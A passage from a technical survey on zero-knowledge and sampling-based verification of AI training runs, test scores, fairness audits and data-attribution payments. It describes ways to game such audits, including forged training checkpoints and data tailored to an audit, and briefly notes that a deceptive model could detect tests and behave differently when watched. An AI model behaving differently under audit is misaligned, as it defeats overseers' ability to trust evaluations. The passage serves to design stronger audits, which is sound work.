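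A modest fine-tuning run might have 1,000 steps of 32 examples each. At 249 seconds per example, one chip would need about 92 days to prove it. The training steps must run in order, but the prover can prove them in parallel because it knows the weights at every step once the run is over. A hundred chips could finish in about 22 hours. A company with a strong reason to prove how it fine-tuned a model could afford this. The proof would cover only the fine-tuning, not the training of the committed original model.

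Extra requirements on the training procedure can make proofs much slower. Liang and colleagues cite about 100 hours for a proof that training on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, followed the rules of differential privacy. These rules limit each example's influence and add random noise.

### Repeating parts of a run

Proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, checks parts of a training run instead of proving every step. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. The verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and checks that the result approximately matches the weights saved at the end. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses this method for checking large training runs and warns that a developer might be able to fake results it never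 computed.

The method is weak because it checks only short stretches of training, and only approximately. Someone with a stolen model can work backwards from its weights and invent a series of saved weights that leads to them in small steps. If each step is small enough, the invented weights will match those obtained by repeating the training to within the tolerance. The forger can also search for training data that push the weights in the required direction. Each stretch then passes the check, although the training never happened. Baker and colleagues list testing for such purpose-made data and code among the unsolved problems.

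Making training exactly repeatable removes the tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* uses software to control the rounding differences between chips so that an auditor can reproduce the run. On Garg and colleagues' logistic regression task, training and auditing together took 7 seconds and 106 KB of storage, compared with 72 seconds and 350 MB for the zero-knowledge proof. However, the auditor has to see the data and the model.

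VeriML combines random sampling with zero-knowledge proofs, so the developer proves only the training steps the verifier picks. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability*, proving one step for a small network that reads handwritten digits took 16.7 seconds, about 11 times as long as the computation itself.

### A blueprint for very large runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to apply sampling and zero-knowledge proofs to pre-training, the long initial run in which a language model learns from general text. Nobody has built the system.

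1. Committed specification: before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the initial weights and a precise description of one training step. The description includes the order in which chips add numbers and the seed that shuffles the data. The auditor sees only the hash, so the method stays secret.
2. Opening proof: the auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer proves one complete step on them. This shows that the specification describes a computation the developer can actually run.
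3. Deterministic training: the developer sets up its chips and software so that repeating a step gives exactly the same bits.
4. Hashes of intermediate values: during each step, the developer hashes six arrays per layer, namely the layer's input and output and the queries, keys, values and output of attention. It publishes the hashes in a chain, so that nobody can change an earlier one without changing all that follow.
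5. Network taps: devices owned by the auditor copy and hash the data that pass between servers.
6. Random challenges: the auditor picks some steps, layers and entries, and the developer proves in zero knowledge that they are correct.

The taps are necessary because the developer supplies all the other records and could otherwise publish a consistent record of a run that never took place on those machines.

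The auditor commits to a random seed for its challenges before training starts and reveals it only after signing the end of the hash chain. The seed determines which steps the auditor checks, so the developer can't keep its deviations away from those steps, and the auditor can't change its selection afterwards.

To answer a challenge, the developer loads the weights it stored for that step and repeats the computation on its own chips. It then passes the numbers as private inputs to a zkVM, a system that proves that an ordinary program ran correctly. The program checks that the numbers match the published hashes, recomputes the selected entries and compares anything sent between servers with the tap's record.

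The blueprint checks the floating-point arithmetic the chips used, so it can't use the random check on matrix products described earlier. Comparing A(Br) with Cr involves adding numbers in two different orders, so rounding would make even a correct product fail. The program has to recompute individual entries instead, which takes roughly 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. If 1 per cent of a matrix's entries were wrong, checking 4,605 random entries would miss the error with probability 10⁻²⁰.

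Sampling steps gives a weaker guarantee. If 1 per cent of the steps are wrong, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing them all. If only one step in a run of 100,000 is wrong, the same sample has a 1 per cent chance of catching it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to detect large-scale cheating, not as a proof of the whole run.

### The estimate of 2 to 10 per cent

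Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's training costs would rise by 2 to 10 per cent for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. That is $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million.

Most of the increase comes from deterministic training, and this part is based on measurements at a much smaller scale. On eight chips and a model with 7 billion weights, determinism slowed training by 1.6 per cent for texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 per cent for texts of 8,192. Larger runs often also split each matrix among the chips within a server. In tests, making the standard software for this deterministic reduced communication speed by at least 64 per cent, and the proposed replacement doesn't exist yet. The allowance of 0.5 to 1.5 per cent for hashing also assumes faster software than anyone has written.

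The developer would pay for the proofs separately. Proving one complete training step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000, while proving a single matrix product would cost about $12. A suggested programme of 10,000 checks on single operations, 600 on one or more layers and 10 on complete steps would cost $326,000, or about a third of a per cent of the budget. This is far less thorough than proving 1,000 complete steps, which would cost about $14 million, more than the estimated increase in training costs.

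The price of a complete step also assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens. Large runs process millions of tokens before each update, and every entry of a weight's gradient sums over all of them. Proving a full update would therefore cost much more than $14,000, unless the auditor also sampled parts of the batch.

Storage is another difficulty. Each copy of the weights takes 810 GB, and the estimate allows for keeping the last 100 copies, or 81 TB. If the auditor reveals its seed only at the end of a 100,000-step run, the developer needs either a thousand times as much storage or a way to recreate any step exactly from occasional saved copies. The auditor could instead issue a separate challenge for each stretch of the run before the developer deletes the weights from that stretch.

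Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specially designed chips. They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic, even for a language model with a million weights. If such a proof turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The auditor's taps also need a stable way to match the bytes on a cable with the arrays in the computation, which Nvidia's communication software doesn't provide.

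Baker and colleagues are cautious about taps as well. Covering all the traffic between chips would require changes to proprietary hardware, and simpler taps outside the servers would capture less of it. Any encrypted traffic a tap captured would be useless without the key.

An honest developer could also fail a challenge, because chips occasionally make errors without reporting them. In a run of this size, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors, and any one of them would look the same as a deliberate change.

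The 36-month target covers only dense models (those that use all their weights for every token) trained in one data centre. It excludes mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. Even if the project met its target, regulators would have to wait longer for a method that covers most leading models.

### Why an earlier estimate was 500,000-fold

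Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues, who reported that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. At that rate, proving a $100 million training run would cost $50 trillion.

The 500,000-fold estimate is for proving the training computation itself, while the 2 to 10 per cent estimate is for running the training repeatably and recording hashes. The blueprint adds proofs only for the small part of the run that the auditor selects.

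Its proofs save time by covering less of the computation, not by proving a given amount faster. Under its own assumptions, proving every matrix product in one step exactly would take 1,024 chips about 170 years. Checking random entries reduces this to seven hours, and most steps need no proof at all. This makes the guarantee weaker than that of a complete proof, which would catch even a single wrong step.

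The older figure may also overstate the overhead of a complete proof with newer systems. VeriLoRA's factor of about 140 is far below 500,000, but it applies to an integer version of the model and a kind of training that leaves almost all the weights unchanged.

### Computing power, data and what remains unproved

The most promising use of the blueprint is to prove that training stayed below a declared limit on computing power. The committed specification determines how many arithmetic operations each training step takes. Each proof adds this number to a running total and shows that the total is still below the limit.

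A developer who wants to exceed the limit secretly could use a larger model, but the commitment to its weights would then have the wrong shape. If it ran extra steps, the taps would record more exchanges between servers than the hash chain contains. It could also train on more data than it declared. If it used α times as much, only a share 1/α of the steps would use declared data, and Q random challenges would catch it with probability

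1 − α^(−Q).

Seven challenges are enough to detect a doubling of the data more than 99 per cent of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a computing limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000, much less than a general audit of the run.

However, the count begins with the committed initial weights, and the basic protocol doesn't show where they came from. This is a serious gap, because a developer could do most of the training elsewhere, commit to the result as its "initial" weights, and then prove that it used little computing power. The auditor could require initial weights generated from a public random seed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a check of this kind as a future upgrade, because everyone would first have to agree on how to generate the weights down to the last bit.

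A proof could also help to show that a run excluded certain data. If the auditor knows that the training steps used only the committed dataset, they can rule out the use of any other data in those steps. To show that the dataset itself excludes a type of content, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on a random sample and proving that it flags less than an agreed share.

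Random sampling can't establish that forbidden material is absent. If the classifier flags none of 3,000 random documents, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it would flag less than 0.1 per cent of the dataset. In a dataset of a billion documents, that could still be almost a million. A better test for the hospital would compare its records with every entry in the dataset. An exact comparison would find copies but miss any record the developer had reworded.

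The proof covers only the run that the developer declared, so it can't rule out other training on machines without taps. It also can't show that the data were accurate or that the developer had a right to them, since stolen and licensed records produce equally valid commitments.

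## Proving test results and audit answers about a hidden model

Regulators and customers often care more about how a model performs than how the developer trained it. Developers usually report test scores, which outsiders can't check while the weights are secret. A zero-knowledge proof can confirm such a score because marking the test is a computation, like running the model.

### From single answers to a score

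*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents an early general system of this kind. The developer runs the model on every question in a public test and makes a separate inference proof for each answer. Every proof includes the same hash of the weights, so readers can see that one model gave all the answers.

The developer can publish the results in three ways. The simplest is to release all the proofs together with the answers. Anyone can then mark the test and look for problems the developer didn't mention, such as a face-recognition model that does well overall but worse on women. But a competitor could train a copy of the model on the published answers. A second option is to add a proof that all the individual proofs are valid, but this still reveals the answers and takes extra work. The third option is a proof that also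 computes the score and reveals nothing else. This protects the developer best, but it would hide the face-recognition model's weakness, so an auditor should decide beforehand how the proof must break down the score.

Some tests are hard to mark inside a proof. HumanEval, a test of programming ability, runs the code a model writes and checks the results. To prove a score without revealing the code, the developer would also have to prove that it ran each program correctly. If a second AI model marks the answers, the proof has to cover that model too.

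In 2024, such proofs were practical only for tiny models. A proof for a small network that reads handwritten digits took 0.3 seconds, but a proof for a single token from a language model with 250,000 weights took 2,781 seconds. At that rate, proving the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take about 32 days. At its reported speed, FlashProve could prove 1,000 answers from Llama 4 Maverick in about two and a half hours. It proves one token by default, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer, though the proven score would be for the integer version of the model.

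A developer could save more work by publishing all its answers and then letting the auditor pick some at random for proof. If the developer had faked 1 per cent of the answers, 300 proofs would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. Faking a smaller share would raise the score by less than one percentage point.

### Questions about the training data

An auditor may also want to know what went into a model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZkAudit, a system that handles questions about the data and the weights together.

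1. The developer publishes a commitment to each training example.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order of the examples, because a developer who chose the order could use it to plant hidden behaviour.
3. The developer proves every training step, starting from random weights or a public model, and commits to the final weights.
4. The auditor sends a function F. The developer applies it to the data and weights, and publishes the result with a proof.

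In principle, F can be any computation, so the developer has to check each request carefully. A function that outputs the training data would be valid, and the developer would presumably refuse it. Harmless-looking functions can also leak information. For example, an auditor allowed to ask whether a particular patient's record is in the data can repeat the question for every patient in a town.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried four kinds of audit on small image-recognition networks and a film recommender.

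| Audit | What the developer proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Where the recommender ranks a given film, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| Censorship, more precise | The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Copyright | That no training image is too similar to the rights holder's image | $108 |
| Demographic | Summary figures on the groups in the training data | $108 |
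| Counterfactual | How recommendations change after training with different inputs or settings | $8,456 |

The censorship audit is for users who suspect that a platform is suppressing an item. The proof gives the rank that the model assigns to the item, which the developer estimates by comparing the item with a random sample of others. If the rank is high and the item still never appears, something other than the model is suppressing it. The cheaper version of the audit used 600 samples. The more precise version used 14,979, about 25 times as many, to get five times the precision.

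In the copyright audit, a neural network reduces each image to a list of numbers, and the proof compares these lists. Somebody has to decide how similar two lists may be, and a court might set a different limit. The test covered 1,020 pictures of flowers at about 10 cents each, so the same audit of a billion images would cost roughly $100 million. The audit covers only the data from the proven training run, so if the developer started from a public model, it doesn't cover the images used to train that model.

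The counterfactual audit costs the most because the developer has to train the model twice and prove both runs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that $8,456 is less than a thousandth of the $13 million that large American companies pay on average for a financial audit. That comparison understates the cost for larger models, since their recommender was tiny and the cost rises with the amount of training.

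Training in whole-number arithmetic reduced accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on three image datasets. On the flower dataset, for example, it fell from 80.4 to 79.7 per cent.

ZkAudit doesn't hide the model's architecture or show that the data are genuine. It also doesn't protect against manipulated training data, which is a serious weakness when the developer is the one manipulating it.

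### Fixing the model before revealing the test

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed how badly an audit can fail if the developer knows the test in advance. They designed training data so that a model trained on it by a standard procedure was right on the audit's cases but wrong on most others. One model scored over 99 per cent in the audit but under 30 per cent on fresh data from the same source. Another treated two groups almost equally in the audit but almost as unequally as possible afterwards.

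Every proof in such an audit would be valid. Even a proof of training wouldn't reveal the manipulation, because the developer did train the model in the prescribed way. Standard statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data didn't reveal it either, and the manipulation worked even when the developer knew only part of the test. Most of the experiments used decision trees, which classify cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Preliminary results for neural networks were similar.

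Luck and colleagues examined nine published audit schemes and found that six were at least partly vulnerable. Three were vulnerable by design. The papers describing the other three don't specify when the developer learns the test, but they suggest using public datasets, which any developer can study beforehand.

The remedy is to lock in the model before the test is revealed. This is called commit-then-challenge, and zkLLMPoT applies it to language models.

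1. The auditor chooses the scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores, and the developer turns the rule and the model's architecture into a circuit.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the texts, commits to the intermediate values and states the score.
5. The developer proves the score. The auditor accepts if the proof is valid and the score is within the range.

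By default, the score measures how well the model predicts each next token of the texts. The auditor can instead compare the score between two groups of texts to check fairness, or compute it for a single record. If the model predicts a private record unusually well, it may have memorised that record. For a safety check, the auditor can write a refusal and measure the probability that the model assigns to it. This is only limited evidence that the model would refuse, because a model can assign a fairly high probability to a refusal and still write something else.

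For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the main operators, not a complete proof. The researchers timed each type of operation separately, using made-up numbers in arrays of the right size, and added up the results. They interpolated some of the times for non-linear operations. The developer also has to commit to the weights once per model, which took another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. Checking took less than half a second.

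The auditor can rely on the test because they saw the developer commit to the model first, but the proof doesn't record that order. A customer who later receives the certificate sees the commitment, the test and the score, but can't tell whether the commitment came before the test. The developer should therefore publish the commitment with a reliable timestamp, and a random number published later could determine the test. *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) uses verifiable random numbers in this way to choose inputs for small networks.

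A test also loses its value once the developer has seen it, because the developer can tune the next version of the model to it. Luck and colleagues conclude that auditors need fresh data for every audit. Somebody has to collect the new cases and work out the right answers, unless the auditor uses multi-party computation to keep the test secret from the developer.

### What a random sample can show

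Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 cases at random after the commitment, and the model fails none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.1 per cent, this is about 5 per cent. A model with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass every case, so the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

For n cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.01 per cent takes 30,000 cases. A single failure in 3,000 cases raises the bound from 0.1 per cent to about 0.16 per cent. Even at 0.1 per cent, a service with a million conversations a day could have 1,000 failures a day.

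If the auditor tolerates some errors, it has to estimate their rate, which takes a larger sample. Luck and colleagues let a model pass if its share of errors on n fresh cases is at most t + δ, where t is the target and δ a margin. A model whose true error rate is at most t will pass, and one whose rate is above t + 2δ will fail, each with a probability of at least

1 − 2e^(−2nδ²).

With a target error rate of 5 per cent, 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 points, the auditor accepts an observed error rate of up to 7 per cent and can conclude that the true rate is at most 9 per cent. The chance of a wrong decision is below one in a thousand. With 40,000 cases, the margin shrinks to 1 point and the auditor can conclude that the true rate is at most 7 per cent. At 131 seconds per case, one chip would need about 15 days for the smaller sample and two months for the larger one.

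These bounds hold only for cases drawn in the same way as the sample. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 includes a request for help with a serious crime. A random sample of 3,000 conversations has a 74 per cent chance of containing no such request, so a model that always helps with serious crimes would probably pass. The auditor can avoid this by drawing a separate sample of such requests. No sample size gives a bound for users who deliberately search for a request that works, because their requests aren't random draws from anything the auditor can sample.

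### Proofs of fairness

Fairness has several competing definitions, and the proof systems differ in which one they use.

FairProof, by Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), gives each person a certificate for the model's decision about them. It is based on individual fairness, the idea that a model should treat similar people alike. The certificate is a distance ε. The decision would stay the same if the person's ordinary characteristics, such as income and debt, changed by any amount up to ε and the sensitive ones, such as sex, changed in any way.

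Suppose a lender scores each applicant as 3x + 4y, where x and y measure income and savings, and approves women with a score of at least 10 and men with at least 12. A woman with x = 2 and y = 3 scores 18. Her distance from the line 3x + 4y = 10 is (18 − 10)/5 = 1.6, and her distance from the men's line is (18 − 12)/5 = 1.2. Her certificate is the smaller distance, 1.2. An applicant with a score of 11 would get a certificate of 0, because the lender would approve a woman with that score and reject a man.

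A neural network with ReLU activations divides the space of possible applicants into many regions and applies a simple linear formula in each. FairProof searches outwards from the applicant's region for the nearest point where the decision changes. The proof covers only the regions searched. The reported distance to that point may be too short but never too long. On a dataset of German credit applications, a certificate took about 1.17 minutes to produce and was 43.5 KB. The networks were very small, and the search becomes much harder as they grow.

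The certificate depends on which characteristics count as sensitive. If a lender treats postcode as an ordinary characteristic, but postcode closely tracks ethnicity, the model can disadvantage an ethnic group whose members still receive good certificates.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) lets a provider prove group fairness for models that make yes-or-no decisions. One version of group fairness, demographic parity, requires approval rates for two groups to differ by no more than a set amount. The provider first proves that its committed model meets the limit on a test dataset. It then answers real customers, who send the auditor commitments to their queries so that the provider can't alter the queries later. Finally, the provider proves that the model was also fair to these customers, and the auditor checks a random sample of the answers.

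The number of answers in the sample hardly depends on how many customers there are. The provider makes the proofs later, so customers wait only about 0.23 seconds. For a network with 42.5 million weights, the audit takes less than 10 seconds per query.

Demographic parity can conflict with accuracy. If 60 per cent of applicants in one group would repay a loan and 40 per cent in another, a model that predicted repayment perfectly would have a gap of 20 percentage points in approval rates. The same model would satisfy equalised odds, which compares error rates and is one of three other definitions that OATH supports. A proof can confirm that a model meets either definition, but the regulator has to choose between them.

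In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) calculate an upper limit on a model's unfairness from its weights and prove that the calculation is correct. This took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million weights. The method doesn't run the model on test cases, so there are none for a developer to manipulate. However, the limit may be much higher than the actual unfairness, so a fair model could still get a poor result.

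### Other ways to game an audit

Committing to a model before the test prevents a developer from tuning the model to that test. Developers have other ways to game the test, some of which work even when they commit first.

A developer who supplies the test data can pick cases that make its model look good. Letting the auditor choose the data prevents this, and OATH goes further by using real customers' queries. But if a lender discourages one group from applying, those people never appear in the figures. The lender could also submit applications from invented people to even out the approval rates, so somebody has to check that the customers exist.

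A developer can also have one model tested and serve another. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) calls this the deployment integrity gap. Inference proofs checked against the tested model's commitment close the gap for the replies they cover, and checking replies at random makes widespread switching risky for the developer.

A commitment doesn't help if a single model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Both kinds of behaviour can be in the same weights, so the tested model and the served model would match. Scaramuzza and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that behaved differently under test conditions. Mixing test cases with real queries makes the tests harder to recognise. This matters most for honesty tests, where a deceptive model would benefit from detecting an audit.

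Developers can also exploit repeated attempts. If a bad model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test, a developer who submits 20 slightly different versions has a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. The developer could then advertise that version without disclosing the failures. Auditors can prevent this by publishing every attempt or by making the test stricter each time.

Fresh test cases can't fix every kind of audit. Luck and colleagues examined a scheme for proving that a developer trained a model with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee assumes that each person appears in the data only once. A developer who enters someone's record several times weakens that person's protection, yet the proof of training remains valid. Luck and colleagues suggest that people could sign their own records so that a proof could rule out duplicates, but nobody has worked out an efficient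 version.

### When a full proof is worth its cost

Scaramuzza and colleagues built ZKMLOps, a framework for running proof-based audits, and compared full proofs with methods that take less computation. They recommend full proofs for on-demand audits, in which an auditor asks about a particular decision, may need to recheck the evidence months later, and doesn't want to rely on a chip maker. Their example is a bank that must show that its approved credit-risk model produced a certain score from approved data.

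For a constant stream of decisions, they recommend sampling or trusted hardware. In their tests, a full proof for a simple model with 110 weights took about 0.6 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long as running the model. Proving one decision in a thousand reduced the average time to 1.5 milliseconds per decision. In published results, running a model on trusted hardware took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as normal.

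The factor of 100,000 is a poor guide to the overhead for language models. It comes from general-purpose proof software and a model that runs in a few millionths of a second. FlashProve's overhead is a factor of less than 100. Full proofs are also unusually well suited to test results because the number of cases depends on the precision the auditor wants, not on the service's number of customers. At Solberg's estimate of about $16 per million tokens, proving 3,000 cases of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $48, probably far less than writing 3,000 new cases.

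The auditor also has to check that the integer model is accurate enough for its purpose. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite rounding errors of up to 0.1 per cent, which could move a credit score across the approval threshold.

They also warn that some proofs may become unreliable as evidence over time. The proof system in their bank example depends on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve, which would let someone forge proofs. They accept this risk for a proof that has to last five to ten years, and suggest proof systems based on hash functions for records that have to last longer.

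## Proving who contributed what

A hospital that licensed its records for a percentage of a model's revenue wants to know how much of the model's value came from its data, but a test score only describes the model as a whole. Companies raise a similar question when they tell investors how much of their work an AI system did. Both claims divide credit for a joint result among its contributors. A proof can confirm that someone applied a given rule for dividing the credit, but people have to agree on the rule first.

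### The Shapley value

The standard rule for data is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. An owner's Shapley value is the amount its data add to the result, averaged over all orders in which the owners could have joined. For a set N of n owners, let v(S) be the benefit of training on the data of the owners in S, such as the gain in accuracy over a baseline. Owner i's value is then

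φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i. The second bracket is what i adds to the group, and the first is the share of all orders in which exactly that group comes before i.

Suppose hospitals A and B could each raise a model's accuracy by 0.20 on their own, and C could raise it by 0.10. A and B together raise it by only 0.22, because their records are nearly the same. A and C together raise it by 0.30, as do B and C, and all three raise it by 0.32.

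| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| B, A, C | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B, C, A | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C, A, B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| C, B, A | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The averages add up to 0.32, so the rule distributes the whole gain. It also gives equal shares to owners who always add the same amount, and nothing to an owner who never adds anything. If a buyer scores the model on two tests, an owner's values for the two tests add up to its value for the combined score. The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties.

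The formula requires a separately trained model for every possible group. Three owners form seven groups, but 20 owners form about a million. At VeriLoRA's speed, proving a million modest fine-tuning runs would take one chip about 250,000 years. Practical methods therefore average over a random sample of the orders in which owners could join, or replace the model with something simpler. The parties have to choose the sample in a way that nobody controls, as they do for the order of the examples in a proof of training.

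The data may vary too. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (Jia and Pei, 2026) considers hospitals that supply a fresh random batch of 500 records for each query. Each hospital's Shapley value changes from batch to batch, so a valid proof for one batch may certify a value that the next batch doesn't reproduce. Jia and Pei estimate the average and spread of these values, which would help a hospital judge whether a low payment reflects its data in general or one unlucky batch.

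### Copies and false names

Without B, A would get 0.20 and C 0.10. If B is a rival that copied A's records and changed them slightly, the copying reduces A's value to 0.11. If A's owner submits the near-copy under the name B, the owner gets a total of 0.22 instead of 0.20. The near-copy did improve the model by 0.02, and C still gets 0.10. But if the owners are dividing a fixed payment, C's share falls from 33.3 to 31.3 per cent, although its data are as useful as before. A proof that the payments follow from the formula would be valid in all these cases.

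A contributor can increase its share of the credit by submitting an exact copy of its data, even though the copy improves nothing. Suppose A alone reaches 0.20, C alone 0.10, and both together only 0.24, because their records overlap. The Shapley values are 0.17 for A and 0.07 for C. If A enters its data twice under two names, it gets 0.18 in total and C gets 0.06. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that copying never lowers the copier's total if each dataset adds less the more data there already are. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports an experiment with handwritten digits in which the copier's combined share rose with each additional copy while the honest party's share fell.

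An owner can also increase its share by splitting its data between names. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives the example of two owners whose data are useless separately but valuable together, so each gets half. If one owner splits its data between two names and the model needs both parts, each of the three names gets a third, and that owner collects two thirds. Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can assign the exact Shapley value to the names people report and also never reward false names.

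In experiments with eight providers, a provider that combined false names with duplicate records received 1.74 times its honest payment. The proposed remedy groups similar records into clusters, keeps one representative of each, and calculates shares for the clusters. This reduced the attacker's payment to 0.96 times the honest amount. However, a provider that split its data among three names without duplicating anything still received about 1.6 times its honest payment, because nothing in the records linked the names.

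The clustering also needs a similarity threshold. When Burnat and Davidson set it too loosely, the clustering merged records from unrelated providers and raised the splitter's payment to 1.84 times the honest amount. Thresholds that worked for images failed for text. A proof could show that an operator applied an agreed threshold to the committed records, but the marketplace would still have to check who is behind each account.

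### Proving the division with ZK-VALUE

Suppose a marketplace operator divides $1 million among hospitals and secretly moves 5 per cent of it from a small rural hospital to a large client. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use this example in *ZK-VALUE* to explain why the other parties need a proof. The rural hospital sees only its own payment, and privacy rules keep the regulator from recalculating the shares from the patients' records.

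1. Each hospital sends its records to the operator and publishes a commitment to them. The buyer does the same with a private set of test cases.
2. The operator calculates a score for every record.
3. The operator publishes a single proof that the scores follow from the committed records, the committed test cases and the agreed formula.
4. Each hospital receives the scores of its own records, with an opening that links them to its commitment. The other hospitals' scores stay hidden.

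Most of the work went into finding a formula for credit that takes little computation to prove. A common shortcut, nearest-neighbour Shapley, predicts the answer for each test case from the most similar training records instead of using the trained model, and gives credit to records that improve the prediction. This needs no retraining, but a proof has to cover the distance between every training record and every test case, and the sorting of those distances. With 50,000 records and 5,000 test cases, there are 250 million distances.

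ZK-VALUE uses hash buckets instead. It treats each record as a point in space and draws random planes through the origin. Records on the same side of every plane share a bucket, so similar records are more likely to land together. If two records are 18 degrees apart, a random plane leaves them on the same side nine times out of ten, and with eight planes they share a bucket 43 per cent of the time. Two records at right angles share one only 0.4 per cent of the time. The system averages the results over several independent sets of planes.

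The records in a test case's bucket then vote on its answer, and the value of a group is the fraction of its votes that are correct. If the bucket contains M records, at least two, and M⁺ of them have the correct label, the Shapley value has a short formula:

- a record with the correct label gets H/M − (M⁺ − 1)(H − 1) / (M(M − 1));
- a record with a wrong label gets −M⁺(H − 1) / (M(M − 1)).

H stands for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M. With three records, two of them correct, H is 11/6. The correct records get 17/36 each and the wrong one gets −10/36, which adds up to two thirds, the fraction of correct votes. Because the formula depends only on counts, the operator can commit to the number of records in each bucket and prove the counts with sumchecks and lookups, without proving anything about individual pairs of records. Increasing the number of test cases from 32 to 4,096 changed the proving time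 by less than 7 per cent.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 12 datasets. On the ten tabular datasets, with 5,000 to 10,000 records each, proving took between 6 and 135 seconds. It took 38 minutes on an image collection with 50,000 records and 24 minutes on another with 60,000. Checking a proof always took less than five seconds, but the proofs were large, from 356 MB to more than 1 GB. Proving nearest-neighbour Shapley directly took about 4 to 20 times as long on seven datasets and ran out of memory on the other five.

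To test the scores, Wang and colleagues corrupted a tenth of the training records and measured the probability that a corrupted record scores below a sound one. For records with a wrong label, the results differed from those of exact nearest-neighbour Shapley by at most 0.033. They give the same limit for records with noise added to their features, but their table shows larger differences. On one dataset the probability was 0.916 with the exact method and 0.840 with the bucket method, though the bucket method did better on several others.

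Finding bad records is also easier than dividing money fairly among good ones. The scores measure how useful a record is in a vote among similar records, but the buyer may be training a different kind of model. The formula works only for classification, so it doesn't cover text that a language model writes.

Copying records also increases a contributor's share under this formula. If two hospitals each have one correct record in a bucket, each gets half the credit. If one of them enters its record twice, each of the three records gets a third, so that hospital gets two thirds. ZK-VALUE's proof doesn't check for duplicates, so it would certify this division. A public source of randomness should choose the planes after everyone has committed, so that the operator can't pick a set that favours its client.

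### Scoring data that the operator can't see

ZK-VALUE hides the records from everyone except the operator, which needs all of them to make the proof. The proof doesn't stop the operator from keeping or selling a copy. The hospitals in the original dispute may not be free to share their data with anyone, in which case they can't use the system.

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Data Valuation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each seller makes its own proof. The system, ZK-DaVal, which Wang and colleagues call ZK-DV, computes a score from the gradients produced by training the buyer's model on the seller's data. The proof shows that the score is consistent with the data and the model without revealing either.

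According to Wang and colleagues, however, ZK-DaVal requires the buyer to show the sellers its test cases, which lets a seller choose records that do well on them. Its largest reported job had 256 images and took about 50 minutes per seller. ZK-VALUE handled 60,000 images in half that time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because ZK-DaVal proves the training of a neural network and ZK-VALUE only counts records in buckets. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the type of score that ZK-DaVal certifies was no better than guessing at finding noisy records.

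Other designs let a buyer judge data before paying for it. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2025) scores data without showing it to the model builder, using less than 15 minutes of online computation for models with millions of weights. *Sell Data to AI Algorithms Without Revealing It* proposes homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so that the buyer can score the data while it stays encrypted. Both could help a hospital negotiate a price, but they don't by themselves divide a finished model's revenue among all its contributors.

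### Contribution scores in federated learning

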